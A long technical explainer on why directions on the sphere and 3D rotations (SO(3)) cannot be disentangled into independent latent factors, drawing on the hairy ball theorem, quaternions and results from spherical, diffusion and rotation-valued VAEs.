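Latitude is a continuous function of p, but longitude jumps from 180° to −180° along a line that joins the poles. Treating longitude as a point on a circle, as with the single rotating object, removes this jump but doesn't help at the poles. When φ = 90°, every λ gives the same p, so the pole has no longitude. Assigning it one doesn't make longitude continuous, because every longitude occurs arbitrarily close to the pole. Two directions that differ by 60° in longitude are only about 1° apart at latitude 89°, and about 0.1° apart at 89.9°.

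Measuring from a different axis only moves the poles. The formula for p is continuous, so a decoder could generate every photograph of the cup from a latitude and a longitude. The failure is in the encoder, which has to recover the longitude from the photograph.

### Why no other pair of coordinates works

Suppose that some other pair (a, b) did work as global coordinates. The sphere would then be homeomorphic to a product A × B, where A and B are the one-dimensional manifolds of values that a and b can take. This leads to a contradiction:

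1. The sphere is compact (closed and bounded) and in one piece. A and B are continuous images of it, so they are too. Each must therefore be a circle or an interval that includes its end points.
2. If either were an interval, the product would have an edge, and the sphere has none. So A and B are both circles, and their product is a torus.
3. A loop on the torus that goes once around A while b stays fixed can't shrink to a point.
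4. Every loop on the sphere can shrink to a point. We first deform the loop slightly into a finite number of short arcs of great circles, which leave some point of the sphere uncovered. The sphere without that point is homeomorphic to a plane, where every loop can shrink.
5. So the sphere is not homeomorphic to a torus.

This rules out two factors that vary independently and together identify the direction. A single continuous quantity such as latitude is still possible, but no second factor can be paired with it to meet both conditions.

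The proof also applies only to the whole sphere. Removing a small cap around each pole leaves a cylinder, on which latitude and longitude are valid factors. Pfau, Higgins and colleagues (2020) point out in *Disentangling by Subspace Diffusion* that generative models often avoid the problem because their training data contain only forward-facing faces or objects seen from a limited range of elevations. A model that separates the two angles on such data has split a cylinder or a rectangle, so its success does not show that the full sphere can be split.

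### Why no direction of change works everywhere

We can also think of a factor as a knob that changes the object in a definite way, whatever state the object is in. Latent traversals rely on this idea. For the cup, turning the knob would move each direction p with a velocity V(p) tangent to the sphere at p, and V would have to be continuous and never zero. No such V exists, because by the hairy ball theorem every continuous tangent vector field on the sphere is zero somewhere.

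Increasing the longitude λ at a constant rate moves p east at a speed proportional to cos φ, where φ is the latitude, so the speed is zero at both poles. If we rescale the speed to 1 everywhere else, the velocity vectors near a pole still point in all directions, so no choice of vector at the pole makes the field continuous there.

The general proof uses the degree of a continuous map f from the sphere to itself. To compute the degree, we pick a typical target point and find all the points that f sends there. We count +1 for each one near which f keeps small anticlockwise circles anticlockwise, as seen from outside the sphere, and −1 for each one near which f makes them clockwise. The degree is the sum of these counts, which is the same for almost every target and doesn't change when we deform f continuously. The identity map has degree 1. The map that sends every p to −p has degree −1 because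 it reverses the direction of small circles.

Now suppose that V exists, and scale it to length 1. For t from 0 to 1, let

f_t(p) = cos(180° × t) p + sin(180° × t) V(p)

As t increases, each p moves along a great circle in the direction of V(p) until it reaches −p. This motion continuously deforms the identity, which has degree 1, into the antipodal map, which has degree −1, and that is impossible. On a circle the same deformation is possible, because the identity and the half turn both have winding number 1.

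A more general result, the Poincaré–Hopf theorem, fixes the sum of the indices of V's zeros. The index of a zero is the number of turns the arrows make as we go once around it. *Geometric approach to fragile topology beyond symmetry indicators* (2020) gives the sum for the sphere as 2, its Euler characteristic. The eastward field has a zero of index 1 at each pole. Some other fields have a single zero of index 2, but every field has at least one zero.

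A knob fails even if we don't fix which direction counts as positive. *Can one factor the classical adjoint of a generic matrix?* extends the theorem to fields that assign each point a line with no preferred direction. If such a field existed on the whole sphere, we could choose a direction along every line consistently, because every loop on the sphere can shrink to a point. This would give a field of arrows that never vanishes, which the theorem rules out.

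This limits methods that look for axes one data point at a time, such as Cunningham's Riemannian ICA. On data that form a sphere, if the two eigenvalues of his matrix D were different everywhere, the eigenvector of the larger one would give a continuous field of tangent lines, which a sphere cannot have. So the eigenvalues must be equal at one or more points, and there the method finds no preferred axes.

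The hairy ball theorem rules out even a single factor that can change every state on the sphere, with or without other factors. Having such a factor and being a product are different requirements, and neither implies the other. Two cups with independent directions have the factor space S² × S², which is a product with one block for each cup. But its Euler characteristic is 2 × 2 = 4, which is nonzero, so every continuous vector field on it has a zero somewhere. On the 3-sphere, the field that gives the point (a, b, c, d) the velocity (−b, a, −d, c) never vanishes. But the 3-sphere is not a product, because one of the factors would have to be a circle, and the product would then contain a loop that can't shrink to a point, while every loop in the 3-sphere can.

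### Storing a direction and splitting it

Whether a direction can be split into separate factors is a different question from how many numbers are needed to store it. A continuous code that gives every direction its own value needs three numbers, and the unit vector p = (x, y, z) is one such code. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, any continuous code with only two numbers gives some pair of opposite directions the same value.

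When Batson and colleagues trained an autoencoder with two latent numbers on the ordinary sphere, it failed to reconstruct points around a single location, as on the circle. One hole is enough because the sphere without a point fits into the plane. They then removed a band around the equator from the training data. This left two caps, which can both be laid flat without tearing, so the network could have reconstructed its training data perfectly. It occasionally laid the caps out this way. More often it filled in the missing band, reconstructing most of it well but failing at one point on the equator. The overall loss was lower in those runs.

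A third latent number removes the need for a tear, but it doesn't split the direction into separate factors. Like the cosine and sine of an angle, x, y and z have to change together, so they form one block that represents a single factor. Van Hulst and colleagues accordingly list spheres, along with circles, intervals and lines, among the elementary factors from which they build latent spaces.

Pfau and colleagues use the curvature of a sphere to recognise it as a single block. If you carry an arrow from the north pole down to the equator, a quarter of the way around it and back up to the pole, without turning the arrow relative to the surface, it comes back rotated by 90°. Round trips like this can turn any direction of change into any other, so no direction can belong to a factor of its own.

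Their method relies on a theorem by de Rham, which applies to a simply connected manifold on which every shortest path can be continued indefinitely. If carrying directions around every loop from a point never mixes some smaller set of them with the rest, the manifold is a product, and its distances combine those of its factors. Pfau and colleagues estimate these sets from data. On samples from S² × S³ × S⁴, they recover one set of directions for each sphere at every data point, without labels. The mixing that prevents latitude and longitude from being separate factors therefore helps to identify position on the sphere as a single factor. But the method needs the true distances on the manifold, which pixel distances may not provide, and it needs every factor to show this kind of mixing, which a circle doesn't.

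### Latent spaces that are spheres

If a direction is one block, the natural latent space for it is a sphere. Davidson, Falorsi and colleagues (2018), in *Hyperspherical Variational Auto-Encoders*, introduced a VAE of this kind, the S-VAE. Its prior is uniform over the sphere, and its encoder returns a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a round Gaussian cloud:

q(z|x) = C(κ) exp(κ μ·z)

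Here μ is the unit vector at the centre of the cloud, κ sets how concentrated the cloud is, and C(κ) makes the total probability 1. At κ = 0 the distribution is uniform.

The KL term depends only on κ. On the ordinary sphere it is κ coth κ − 1 + ln(κ / sinh κ), which is about 2.0 nats at κ = 10. It therefore favours no position on the sphere, whereas a Gaussian prior pulls every code towards the origin. Davidson and colleagues demonstrated the difference by mapping points from a circle into 100 dimensions with some noise. The codes of an ordinary VAE collapsed around the origin, while the S-VAE recovered the circle almost perfectly.

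Davidson and colleagues also trained the S-VAE on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With two latent dimensions, its average log-likelihood was −132.5, against −135.7 for an ordinary VAE (higher is better). With 40 dimensions it did worse, at −90.9 against −88.9. They attribute the gain in low dimensions to the S-VAE not pulling latent points towards the centre. The gain is not evidence that the model found the factors behind handwritten digits, because nobody has shown that those factors form a sphere.

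The weaker results in high dimensions may come from using a single κ for all dimensions. Davidson, Tomczak and Gavves (2019), in *Increasing Expressivity of a Hyperspherical VAE*, replaced the single sphere with a product of smaller ones, each with its own κ, and got better likelihoods on three image collections. In the extreme case, a product of 40 circles, training was usually too unstable to finish.

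The hairy ball theorem also makes sampling difficult in these models. Training a VAE requires a formula that turns random noise into a sample near μ and varies smoothly with μ. One method is to draw a random step at the south pole and then rotate the sphere so that the south pole lands on μ. The rotation cannot depend continuously on μ, because it would then carry a fixed tangent arrow at the south pole to every point of the sphere and produce a continuous tangent field that never vanishes, which the theorem rules out. Pérez Rey, Menkovski and Portegies (2019), in *Diffusion Variational Autoencoders*, believe that the S-VAE's sampling formula has a discontinuity of this kind. The formula uses a reflection that carries a fixed vector to μ, and this reflection cannot be extended continuously to the case where μ equals that vector. The distribution itself still varies continuously with μ.

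Their own model, the diffusion VAE, avoids the problem by not choosing a rotation. Its encoder returns a point on the latent manifold and a time t. A random walk starts at that point, and its position at time t is the code. Each step goes in a random direction in the surrounding three-dimensional space, and the model then moves the result to the nearest point on the sphere. This works on other closed manifolds too.

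A spherical latent space is the wrong choice when the factors form a different space. Pérez Rey and colleagues shifted a periodic picture horizontally and vertically, so that whatever left one edge came back at the opposite one, which makes the factor space a torus. The diffusion VAE recovered the shifts when its latent space was also a torus. When they used a sphere instead, the model typically left large parts of the latent space empty, and its average squared error was about three times as high.

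### Degree as a test of an encoder

Even with a spherical latent space, training may not produce a homeomorphism. When the data form a sphere, the map from true direction to code is a map from the sphere to itself, so it has a degree. A homeomorphism sends exactly one point to each target, so its degree is 1 or −1, and an encoder of any other degree is not a homeomorphism. For example, an encoder that leaves part of the latent sphere empty has degree 0, because it sends no points there.

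If the encoder has degree 1 or −1, its codes cover the whole sphere, and by a theorem of Hopf we could deform the encoder into a homeomorphism. But the encoder may still have folds. For example, three directions can share a code and count +1, −1 and +1, which add up to a degree of 1.

*Topological degree as a discrete diagnostic for disentanglement* (Ravelonanosy, Menkovski and Portegies, 2024) gives an algorithm that computes the degree of a trained encoder. The algorithm divides the sphere of true directions and the latent sphere into triangles, and rounds the code of each corner on the first sphere to a nearby corner on the second. It then counts how many times the triangles on the latent sphere are covered, subtracting coverings that reverse orientation. A steeper encoder needs smaller triangles, and the user has to know the map from true directions to data.

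They tested it on patterns of light and dark bands around an axis, given by the spherical harmonic of an odd degree L (unrelated to the degree of the encoder). L had to be odd because for even L the pattern would look the same upside down, and opposite directions would give the same data. They rotated each pattern in 4,266 random ways and recorded each result as 2L + 1 coefficients rather than as an image. Half of the training data had labels, and an extra loss term encouraged the codes to rotate along with the patterns. The score in the last two columns measures how far the codes depart from rotating with the patterns, with 0 as the ideal.

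| L | Diffusion VAE, runs ending at degree ±1 | S-VAE, runs ending at degree ±1 | Diffusion VAE, score | S-VAE, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.013 | 0.002 |
| 7 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.008 | 0.29 |
| 11 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.09 | 0.35 |

At L = 7, every run of both models passed the degree test, but the scores were much worse than at L = 5. The test can detect an encoder that wraps the sphere wrongly, but it doesn't measure how accurately the codes follow the directions.

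Ravelonanosy and colleagues measured the degree before and after training in 15 further runs of the diffusion VAE, with L = 3, 5 and 7. Twelve encoders started at degree 0, two at 2 and one at −1. All 15 ended at 1 or −1. Training can therefore correct a wrong initial degree. If the codes could only move continuously during training, the degree could not change, as Esmaeili and colleagues showed for winding numbers on the circle.

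Ravelonanosy and colleagues conclude that the diffusion VAE can overcome this obstruction. It did in their runs, but they used what they describe as a relatively high amount of labelled data, and the labels directly favour the correct wrapping. They say that far fewer labels are enough for small L, but they have not studied this systematically. Labels alone don't guarantee success, since the S-VAE had the same labels and still ended at a wrong degree in eight of its ten runs with L = 9 and 11.

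## Three-dimensional rotation: why SO(3) has no independent coordinates

A photograph of the paper cup in mid-air shows only which way its open end is pointing. A mug has a handle, so its photograph also changes when the mug spins about its own axis, and its orientation has three degrees of freedom instead of two. We can describe an orientation by the rotation that carries the mug there from a standard pose. This rotation is a 3 × 3 matrix R with RᵀR = I and determinant 1, and all such matrices form SO(3). No three numbers can serve as separate factors over the whole of SO(3), including the pitch, roll and yaw that pilots use, so an encoder cannot find three that do.

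### The order of two turns matters

Rx(θ), Ry(θ) and Rz(θ) denote the rotations by θ about three fixed axes, with z vertical. Suppose the mug's handle points along the y-axis. A quarter turn about x moves it to the z-axis, and a quarter turn about z then leaves it there. In the opposite order, the turn about z moves the handle to −x, and the turn about x leaves it there. The final orientation therefore depends on the order of the turns, whereas the mug ends up in the same place whether it slides left or forward first.

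As Pfau and colleagues point out, this makes analogies between rotations ambiguous. People often complete "a is to b as c is to d" by computing d = b + c − a from the latent codes. If b shows the mug after a quarter turn about x, and c shows it after a quarter turn about z, then d could be either of the two orientations above, but the formula gives only one. The ambiguity disappears if the two changes belong to different factors, such as orientation and lighting.

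The order effect also rules out coordinates in which turns about different axes change different numbers. Suppose u, v and w are coordinates for orientation, turns about x change only u, and turns about z change only v. Then no sequence of these turns changes w. But every rotation has the form Rz(a)Rx(b)Rz(c), so these turns can reach every orientation, and w would have to be constant.

Restricting the range of orientations doesn't make the coordinates independent. If we turn the mug 10° about x, then 10° about z, then −10° about x and −10° about z, it ends up about 1.7° from its starting orientation, turned about an axis close to y. Small turns about x and z therefore change w as well.

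### Gimbal lock

Coordinates don't have to match turns about fixed axes, so this argument doesn't rule out other choices. The usual choice is the Euler angles a, b and c, with R = Rz(a)Ry(b)Rx(c), where Rx(c) acts first.

These angles fail at b = 90°. Since Ry(90°) carries the x-axis to −z, turning by c about x before it has the same effect as turning by −c about z after it:

Rz(a) Ry(90°) Rx(c) = Rz(a) Rz(−c) Ry(90°) = Rz(a − c) Ry(90°)

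When b = 90°, only the difference a − c matters, so the angles (30°, 90°, 10°) and (50°, 90°, 30°) describe the same orientation. Changing either a or c turns the mug about the vertical, and changing b turns it about one horizontal axis. No small change of the angles turns it about the other horizontal axis, which is called gimbal lock. At b = 89° such a turn is possible, but a and c have to change about 57 times as fast as the mug turns.

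The cause is the same as for longitude. R carries the x-axis to the direction (cos a cos b, sin a cos b, −sin b), which has longitude a and latitude −b. Gimbal lock therefore occurs when this direction reaches a pole, where longitude isn't continuous. Xiang and Li (2020) prove in *Revisiting the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks* that Euler angles can't be a continuous function of orientation in any neighbourhood of a locked orientation. Using the axes in a different order only moves the lock to other orientations.

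### A full turn and its double

The general proof uses one full turn about the vertical, the loop Rz(360° × t) for t from 0 to 1. This loop can't shrink to a point in SO(3), but two full turns can. Here is a deformation that shrinks two turns:

γ_s(t) = R_u(s)(360° × t) Rz(360° × t)

The axis u(s) moves from z to −z as s goes from 0 to 1. At s = 0 both rotations are about z, so the mug makes two full turns. At s = 1 the rotations are about opposite axes and cancel, so the mug doesn't move. For every s in between, the mug starts and ends in the standard pose, because both rotations complete a full turn.

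To see that a single turn can't shrink, we use unit quaternions, which are points on the 3-sphere. A rotation by θ about the unit axis (x, y, z) has the quaternion

q = (cos(θ/2), x sin(θ/2), y sin(θ/2), z sin(θ/2))

Adding 360° to θ leaves the rotation unchanged but reverses the sign of q, so q and −q represent the same rotation. If we follow the quaternion continuously along a loop of rotations, it ends at either its starting value or its negative. These two values are a distance 2 apart, so gradually deforming the loop can't change one outcome into the other. The quaternion ends where it started for a mug that never moves, but one full turn about z takes it from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (−1, 0, 0, 0), because θ/2 covers only 180°. The loop traced by a full turn therefore can't shrink to a point.

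SO(3) is not homeomorphic to a product of lines, intervals and circles. In such a product, a loop can shrink to a point exactly when its winding number around every circle is zero. Going around the loop twice doubles each winding number, so the doubled loop can shrink only if the original can. But SO(3) contains a loop that cannot shrink even though its double can.

Splitting SO(3) into a two-dimensional block and a single coordinate also fails. SO(3) is compact and has no edge, so the coordinate would have to run around a circle. A loop once around that circle couldn't shrink to a point, no matter how many times we repeated it. But every loop in SO(3) can shrink if we go around it twice, because its quaternion then returns to its starting point and traces a loop on the 3-sphere, where all loops can shrink. We therefore can't describe the mug by the direction of its open end and an independent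 spin angle. Since 3 can only be split as 1 + 1 + 1 or 2 + 1, SO(3) is not a product of lower-dimensional manifolds.

### Three motions that never stop

Turning the mug at a constant rate about the x-axis, the y-axis or the vertical always changes its orientation, and the three motions are independent at every orientation. SO(3) therefore has three tangent fields that never vanish. The hairy ball theorem, which rules out even one such field on the sphere, doesn't apply to SO(3).

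A knob that turns the object about the vertical does nothing to the cup when its open end points straight up. With the mug, each of the three knobs changes the mug's orientation from every starting position, so a person who tested one knob on many starting images would find nothing wrong. The knobs fail as coordinates only because the result depends on the order in which we use them.

### Why SO(3) is not a direct product of groups

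Instead of the space of orientations, we can try to split the transformations. A group G is a direct product G₁ × G₂ if every element of G has exactly one expression as g₁g₂, with g₁ in G₁ and g₂ in G₂, and every element of G₁ commutes with every element of G₂. SO(3) has no such decomposition into smaller groups:

1. Suppose that it has one, and that neither group consists of the identity alone. Let g be an element of G₁ that rotates by an angle θ, not a multiple of 360°, about an axis u.
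2. For any rotation R, the product RgR⁻¹ rotates by θ about the axis Ru. Write R = g₁g₂. Since g₂ commutes with g, RgR⁻¹ equals g₁gg₁⁻¹, which belongs to G₁. So G₁ contains a rotation by θ about every axis.
3. Every h in G₂ commutes with all of these rotations. If h commutes with a rotation about an axis, it carries that axis to itself, possibly reversed.
4. So h carries every axis to itself. Only the identity does that, which contradicts the assumption about G₂.

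The algebraic and topological questions can have different answers. The position and angle of a mug on a table form a product space, however we move the mug. If we turn it about its own centre, slides and turns commute and form a direct product. But if we turn it about a corner of the table, its position changes too, so the order of slides and turns matters and they no longer form a direct product.

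### The symmetry-based definition

Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, base their definition on transformations instead of generative factors. Let W be the set of states of the world, G a group of transformations of those states, and Z the space of codes. The map f from W to Z first produces an image of a state and then encodes it. If G is a direct product G₁ × … × Gₙ, then f is disentangled with respect to this decomposition when it meets three conditions:

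- Each transformation g in G also acts on the codes.
- The map f is equivariant, which means that f(g·w) = g·f(w) for every g and every state w. Transforming the object and then encoding it gives the same code as encoding it first and then transforming the code.
- Z is made up of blocks Z₁, …, Zₙ, and the transformations in Gᵢ change only the block Zᵢ.

The representation is also linear if every transformation acts on its block as a matrix. A block can have any number of coordinates, and its axes don't have to point in particular directions.

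The main example Higgins and colleagues use is an object that moves horizontally and vertically on a grid and changes colour around a colour wheel. When it leaves the grid on one side, it comes back on the other. This world has three commuting groups of transformations, each going around a circle, so a cosine and a sine for each circle give a linear disentangled representation with six numbers. They also trained a VAE on pictures of this world. Three of its coordinates approximately followed the two positions and the colour, but the codes did not form closed circles.

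For rotations in three dimensions, the definition gives one group and therefore one block. If the object can also change colour, the group is SO(3) × G_c, where G_c contains the colour changes. The code then has one block for orientation and another for colour.

Whether this is good enough depends on what we want from disentanglement. Higgins and colleagues assign all rotations to a single block in one place, but write elsewhere that a disentangled representation of 3D rotation "is not possible". Under their definition, pitch, roll and yaw are not separate factors. But someone who needs only the colour can still ignore the orientation block, and "orientation" is a factor that people can name. This is useful, though much less useful than a list of numbers that we can interpret one at a time.

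The definition is also easy to satisfy with a single block. If f is one-to-one, we can always define the action on codes by g·z = f(g·f⁻¹(z)), and the first two conditions then hold. Even an encoder that assigned a distinct code to each of the mug's orientations at random would pass. Only an extra requirement, such as continuity or linearity, excludes it. The first two columns of R meet both requirements, because a rotation g multiplies each column by the same matrix.

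Another weakness is that a group may have decompositions that nobody would call natural. Suppose an object moves around a ring of six positions, numbered from 0 to 5. We can encode its position by whether the number is odd or even, together with its remainder after division by 3. Moving three places changes only the first part, and moving two places changes only the second, so this code is disentangled, although neither part is a factor that people would recognise. (Higgins and colleagues say that such a split is possible for any number of positions that isn't prime, and give 4 as an example. It is not possible for 4, where a single step takes four repetitions to return to the start, while in a product of two groups of size 2 every move returns after two.)

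Higgins and colleagues assume that the world has a natural decomposition and leave finding it to later work. They suggest that an agent could discover it by acting and observing which properties stay the same.

### Why a continuous code needs five numbers

A latent block for orientation needs more than three numbers. Zhou, Barnes and colleagues (2018) note in *On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks* that SO(3) is homeomorphic to the space of lines through the origin in four dimensions. Each line meets the 3-sphere in two unit quaternions, q and −q, which represent the same rotation. Topologists have shown that this space embeds in five-dimensional Euclidean space, but not in four dimensions or fewer. Roughly, a closed three-dimensional manifold in four-dimensional space would divide that space into an inside and an outside. Loops that shrink to a point only when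 traversed more than once would then have to come in paired kinds, but SO(3) has only one kind. Quaternions therefore can't be a continuous code, even though they use four numbers for three degrees of freedom.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a code with six numbers, the first two columns of R. The third column is always their cross product, so it adds no information. When a network outputs six numbers, they form two vectors a₁ and a₂ that are usually neither perpendicular nor of length 1. A fixed formula, the Gram–Schmidt process, turns them into a rotation matrix with columns b₁, b₂ and b₃:

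b₁ = a₁ / ‖a₁‖

b₂ = c / ‖c‖, where c = a₂ − (b₁·a₂) b₁

b₃ = b₁ × b₂

For example, a₁ = (2, 0, 0) and a₂ = (3, 0, 5) give b₁ = (1, 0, 0), b₂ = (0, 0, 1) and b₃ = (0, −1, 0), which is a quarter turn about the x-axis. The formula fails only if a₁ is zero or a₂ is a multiple of a₁. None of the six numbers is an angle, and they have to change together, as a cosine and a sine do.

The five-number code keeps two of these numbers and compresses the other four into three. It scales the four to length 1, which gives a point on the 3-sphere, and projects this point from a pole into flat space. The first two columns of a rotation matrix never map to the pole, so the code stays continuous.

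Zhou and colleagues compared the codes by training a network to convert a rotation matrix into each code and using a fixed formula to convert the code back into a matrix. With the five- and six-number codes, no test error exceeded 2°. With quaternions, Euler angles, or an axis and an angle, most errors were below 25°, but some reached 180°.

They also trained networks to estimate the rotation of an airplane represented as a cloud of points. With the six-number code, about 95% of the errors were below 5°, whereas with Euler angles about 10% were above 25°. The five-number code did worse than the six-number code on this task, which Zhou and colleagues tentatively attribute to the projection distorting the training signal. Networks that output all nine entries of the matrix, with Gram–Schmidt applied only afterwards, also did worse than the six-number code. *On Representation of 3D Rotation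 in the Context of Deep Learning* (Pravdová, Gajdošech and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that the continuous codes did better for estimating rotations from pictures of an object made of five cubes.

Zhou and colleagues also mention a study of robot arms in which networks achieved very low errors using the cosines and sines of Euler angles. The joints in that study could turn only within a limited range, which avoided the orientations where the angles fail.

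### An unavoidable error of 180°

Zhou and colleagues argue that quaternions are discontinuous by finding jumps in one formula for computing them. Xiang and Li object that a network doesn't have to learn that formula, and that its jumps don't determine how large a continuous network's error must be. They prove that any continuous function from rotations to unit quaternions is wrong by 180°, the largest possible error, for some rotation.

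The proof resembles the one for the circle. Suppose the mug turns once about z, and let h(t) be the quaternion that follows the turn continuously, so that h(1) = −h(0). Let v(t) be the inner product of h(t) and the network's output. The mug ends in its original pose, so the network's output is the same at both ends, and v(1) = −v(0). Since v is continuous, it must be zero at some point of the turn. The angle between the rotations of two quaternions p and q is 2 arccos|p·q|, so the network's output is wrong by 180° at that point. The same result holds for Euler angles, because we can compute a quaternion continuously from them.

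If one network must fail somewhere, we could use several that fail at different rotations, with a classifier to choose among them. Xiang and Li prove that three networks are not enough. Each network is a continuous function, so the inner product of q with its output is continuous on the 3-sphere, and it changes sign when q does. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, all three inner products are zero for some q, so all three networks are wrong by 180° for that rotation. Four networks are enough. The following table gives results for 100 million random rotations.

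| Code | Mean error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| One quaternion | 0.33° | 180.0° |
| Four quaternions and a classifier | 0.02° | 0.11° |
| One set of Euler angles | 0.74° | 180.0° |
| Four sets of Euler angles and a classifier | 0.23° | 3.67° |
| Five numbers | 0.08° | 0.43° |
| Six numbers | 0.02° | 0.09° |

The means for the single quaternion and the single set of Euler angles are low, so a test could easily miss the failure. The four sets of Euler angles had to use two different orders of axes, because sets with the same order would all have gimbal lock at the same orientations.

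Four quaternions match the accuracy of the six-number code, but the classifier switches abruptly between networks, so they form a set of local codes rather than a continuous global one. The six-number code relies on every orientation looking different, so it fails for objects that look the same after some rotations.

### A latent space of rotations

The work on codes mostly used networks that learned from known rotations. In *Explorations in Homeomorphic Variational Auto-Encoding*, Falorsi, de Haan and colleagues (2018) built a VAE whose latent variable is itself a rotation, with a uniform prior on SO(3). Its encoder returns a central rotation and the amount of noise. To sample a code, the model draws a random three-dimensional vector, converts it into a rotation whose axis is the vector's direction and whose angle is its length, and multiplies the result by the central rotation. Multiplication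 can carry noise from the identity to every other rotation in a way that varies continuously with the destination, and this property also gives SO(3) its three vector fields that never vanish. On the sphere, there is no continuous way to choose rotations that carry noise from one fixed point to every other point.

The encoder still has to produce a rotation from the ordinary numbers that a network outputs. Falorsi and colleagues compared four ways of doing so:

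- Three numbers give a vector whose direction is the axis and whose length is the angle.
- Four numbers, scaled to length 1, give a quaternion.
- Five numbers give a unit vector for the axis and a point on a circle for the angle.
- Six numbers give two vectors, from which the model computes a rotation matrix as in the Gram–Schmidt formula.

They first applied rotations to a fixed vector in 64 dimensions and trained noise-free autoencoders on the results. The two-vector method had a reconstruction error of 0.01, and its code did not jump on any of 1,000 test paths. The other three methods had errors from 0.29 to 4.02, and their codes jumped on at least 99% of the paths.

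*Topological Constraints on Homeomorphic Auto-Encoding* (de Haan and Falorsi, 2018) explains this result with topology. For an encoder to give every orientation its own code continuously, every space the code passes through on the way to SO(3) must contain a homeomorphic copy of SO(3). Neither three-dimensional flat space nor the 3-sphere does. In the 3-sphere, a full turn of the mug would become a loop that can shrink to a point, and mapping that deformation to SO(3) would shrink the full turn there, which is impossible. Pairs of an axis and an angle form S² × S¹, which has the same dimension as SO(3), so a copy of SO(3) would have to fill it. SO(3) would then be a product, which it is not. Pairs of vectors do contain a copy of SO(3), formed by the perpendicular pairs of unit vectors.

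Even the two-vector encoder can't be continuous on all possible images. De Haan and Falorsi extend the argument about photographs fading to grey, which was made for the circle, to other manifolds with non-trivial topology. Training therefore has to keep the encoder's two vectors from becoming parallel on real photographs.

In the harder test, Falorsi and colleagues trained on a million images of a randomly oriented cube with differently coloured faces and a coloured ball at each corner. They tried an ordinary decoder and one with rotation built in. The second decoder learns numbers that describe a pattern on a sphere, applies the latent rotation to this pattern with exact formulas, and then uses a network to draw the image.

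The SO(3) models also use two extra loss terms. Turning the cube about the camera's line of sight only rotates the picture, so the equivariance term encourages the decoder to rotate its output image in the same way when the code turns about that axis. The continuity term requires pairs of images from nearby orientations and penalises differences between their codes. The table gives the negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. All the SO(3) models in it use the two-vector encoder.

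| Latent space | Decoder | Extra loss terms | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 3 dimensions | ordinary | none | 140.7 |
| Gaussian, 10 dimensions | ordinary | none | 64.0 |
| Gaussian, 30 dimensions | ordinary | none | 55.7 |
| SO(3) | ordinary | both | 123.6 |
| SO(3) | rotation built in | none | 235.2 |
| SO(3) | rotation built in | continuity | 87.4 |
| SO(3) | rotation built in | equivariance | 75.6 |
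| SO(3) | rotation built in | both | 46.9 |

The best model had the right latent space, but without the two extra terms it did worse than a three-dimensional Gaussian. With the ordinary decoder, the two-vector encoder scored 123.6, slightly worse than two of the encoders that topology rules out, axis-angle (106.0) and quaternion (111.8).

The models with 10- and 30-dimensional Gaussian latents came fairly close to the best likelihood. But when Falorsi and colleagues moved gradually between codes in the 10-dimensional model, the decoded cube jumped from one orientation to another. The codes lay in disconnected patches. The cube turned smoothly along similar paths in the best SO(3) model.

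The learning was also not fully unsupervised, because the pairs of nearby images added information about which orientations are neighbours, and the designers knew in advance that the images differed only by rotation. Falorsi and colleagues list the need to know the manifold beforehand as a limitation of their method.

### Separating orientation from lighting

In those images orientation was the only factor, so the model had nothing to separate it from. Pfau and colleagues tested the separation of blocks with their method for recognising product manifolds, GEOMANCER, which works as follows:

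1. Connect each data point to its nearest neighbours, and use PCA to estimate the directions in which the data vary around it.
2. For each pair of neighbours, find the rotation that best aligns the directions at one point with those at the other.
3. Assign a matrix to every point so that the matrices change as little as possible between neighbours, after this alignment. On a product manifold, the matrices that project onto the directions of one factor don't change at all.
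4. Use these matrices to group the directions at each point into one set per factor.

With enough samples from products of spheres and rotation groups, the method found the right sets of directions for up to five factors. It succeeded even with rotation groups, although the theorem behind it guarantees a global split only when every loop can shrink to a point, which isn't true of rotation groups. So the method can separate orientation from other factors, even though orientation itself can't be split into three independent angles because the order of rotations matters.

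To test the method on images, Pfau and colleagues rendered a rabbit and a dragon in orientations drawn uniformly from SO(3), lit from directions drawn uniformly from the sphere. The method should find a three-dimensional block for orientation and a two-dimensional one for light. The table gives the average angle, in radians, between the true blocks and those it found, where guessing would give about 1.26.

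| Input to the method | Rabbit | Dragon |
|---|---|---|
| True factors | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| True factors, each coordinate rescaled at random | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| True factors after a random linear map | 1.42 | 1.26 |
| Code computed only from which states are neighbours | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Pixels | 1.25 | 1.26 |
| β-VAE codes | 1.30 | 1.15 |

The method separated the factors almost perfectly when its input was the true factors. It did no better than guessing when that input was first passed through a random linear map, which keeps all the information about the factors but changes the distances between states. It failed in the same way on pixels and on the codes of a β-VAE. It separated the factors fairly well when given a list of neighbouring states, but Pfau and colleagues took that list from the true factors, which a learner with only images doesn't have. In 2020 they wrote that separating out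 full 3D rotation using only pixels, without side information, was an open problem. Some other methods for learning symmetry-based representations get side information from an agent's actions, but according to Pfau and colleagues, nobody had yet applied those methods to products of more than two factors.

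## Rotated digits and shapes: what symmetric images do to an encoder

A mug with a handle looks different at every angle, but a square looks the same after a quarter turn. Data sets with many kinds of shape usually contain some that are symmetric, or nearly so, and a continuous encoder then can't keep the angle in its own block of latent variables for all of them. The difficulty is separating the angle from the shape. The angle alone can be represented by its cosine and sine, because these pictures turn only in the image plane.

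### Rotation with one digit and with ten

Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny (2021), in *Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators*, trained a VAE, a β-VAE and a β-VAE with gradually increasing capacity on MNIST digits rotated by multiples of 36°. When the data contained only the digit 4, each model had a latent coordinate that, when varied, rotated the digit through a range of orientations. When the data contained all ten digits, no coordinate did this without also changing the digit's shape.

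To measure the failure, they encoded each test image at all ten angles, computed how much each latent coordinate varied, and found that many did. This could also happen if the codes varied within a single plane tilted relative to the axes, so they applied PCA to each image's ten codes and again found variance in many directions. But PCA detects only flat subspaces, so a strongly bent loop of codes would have given the same result.

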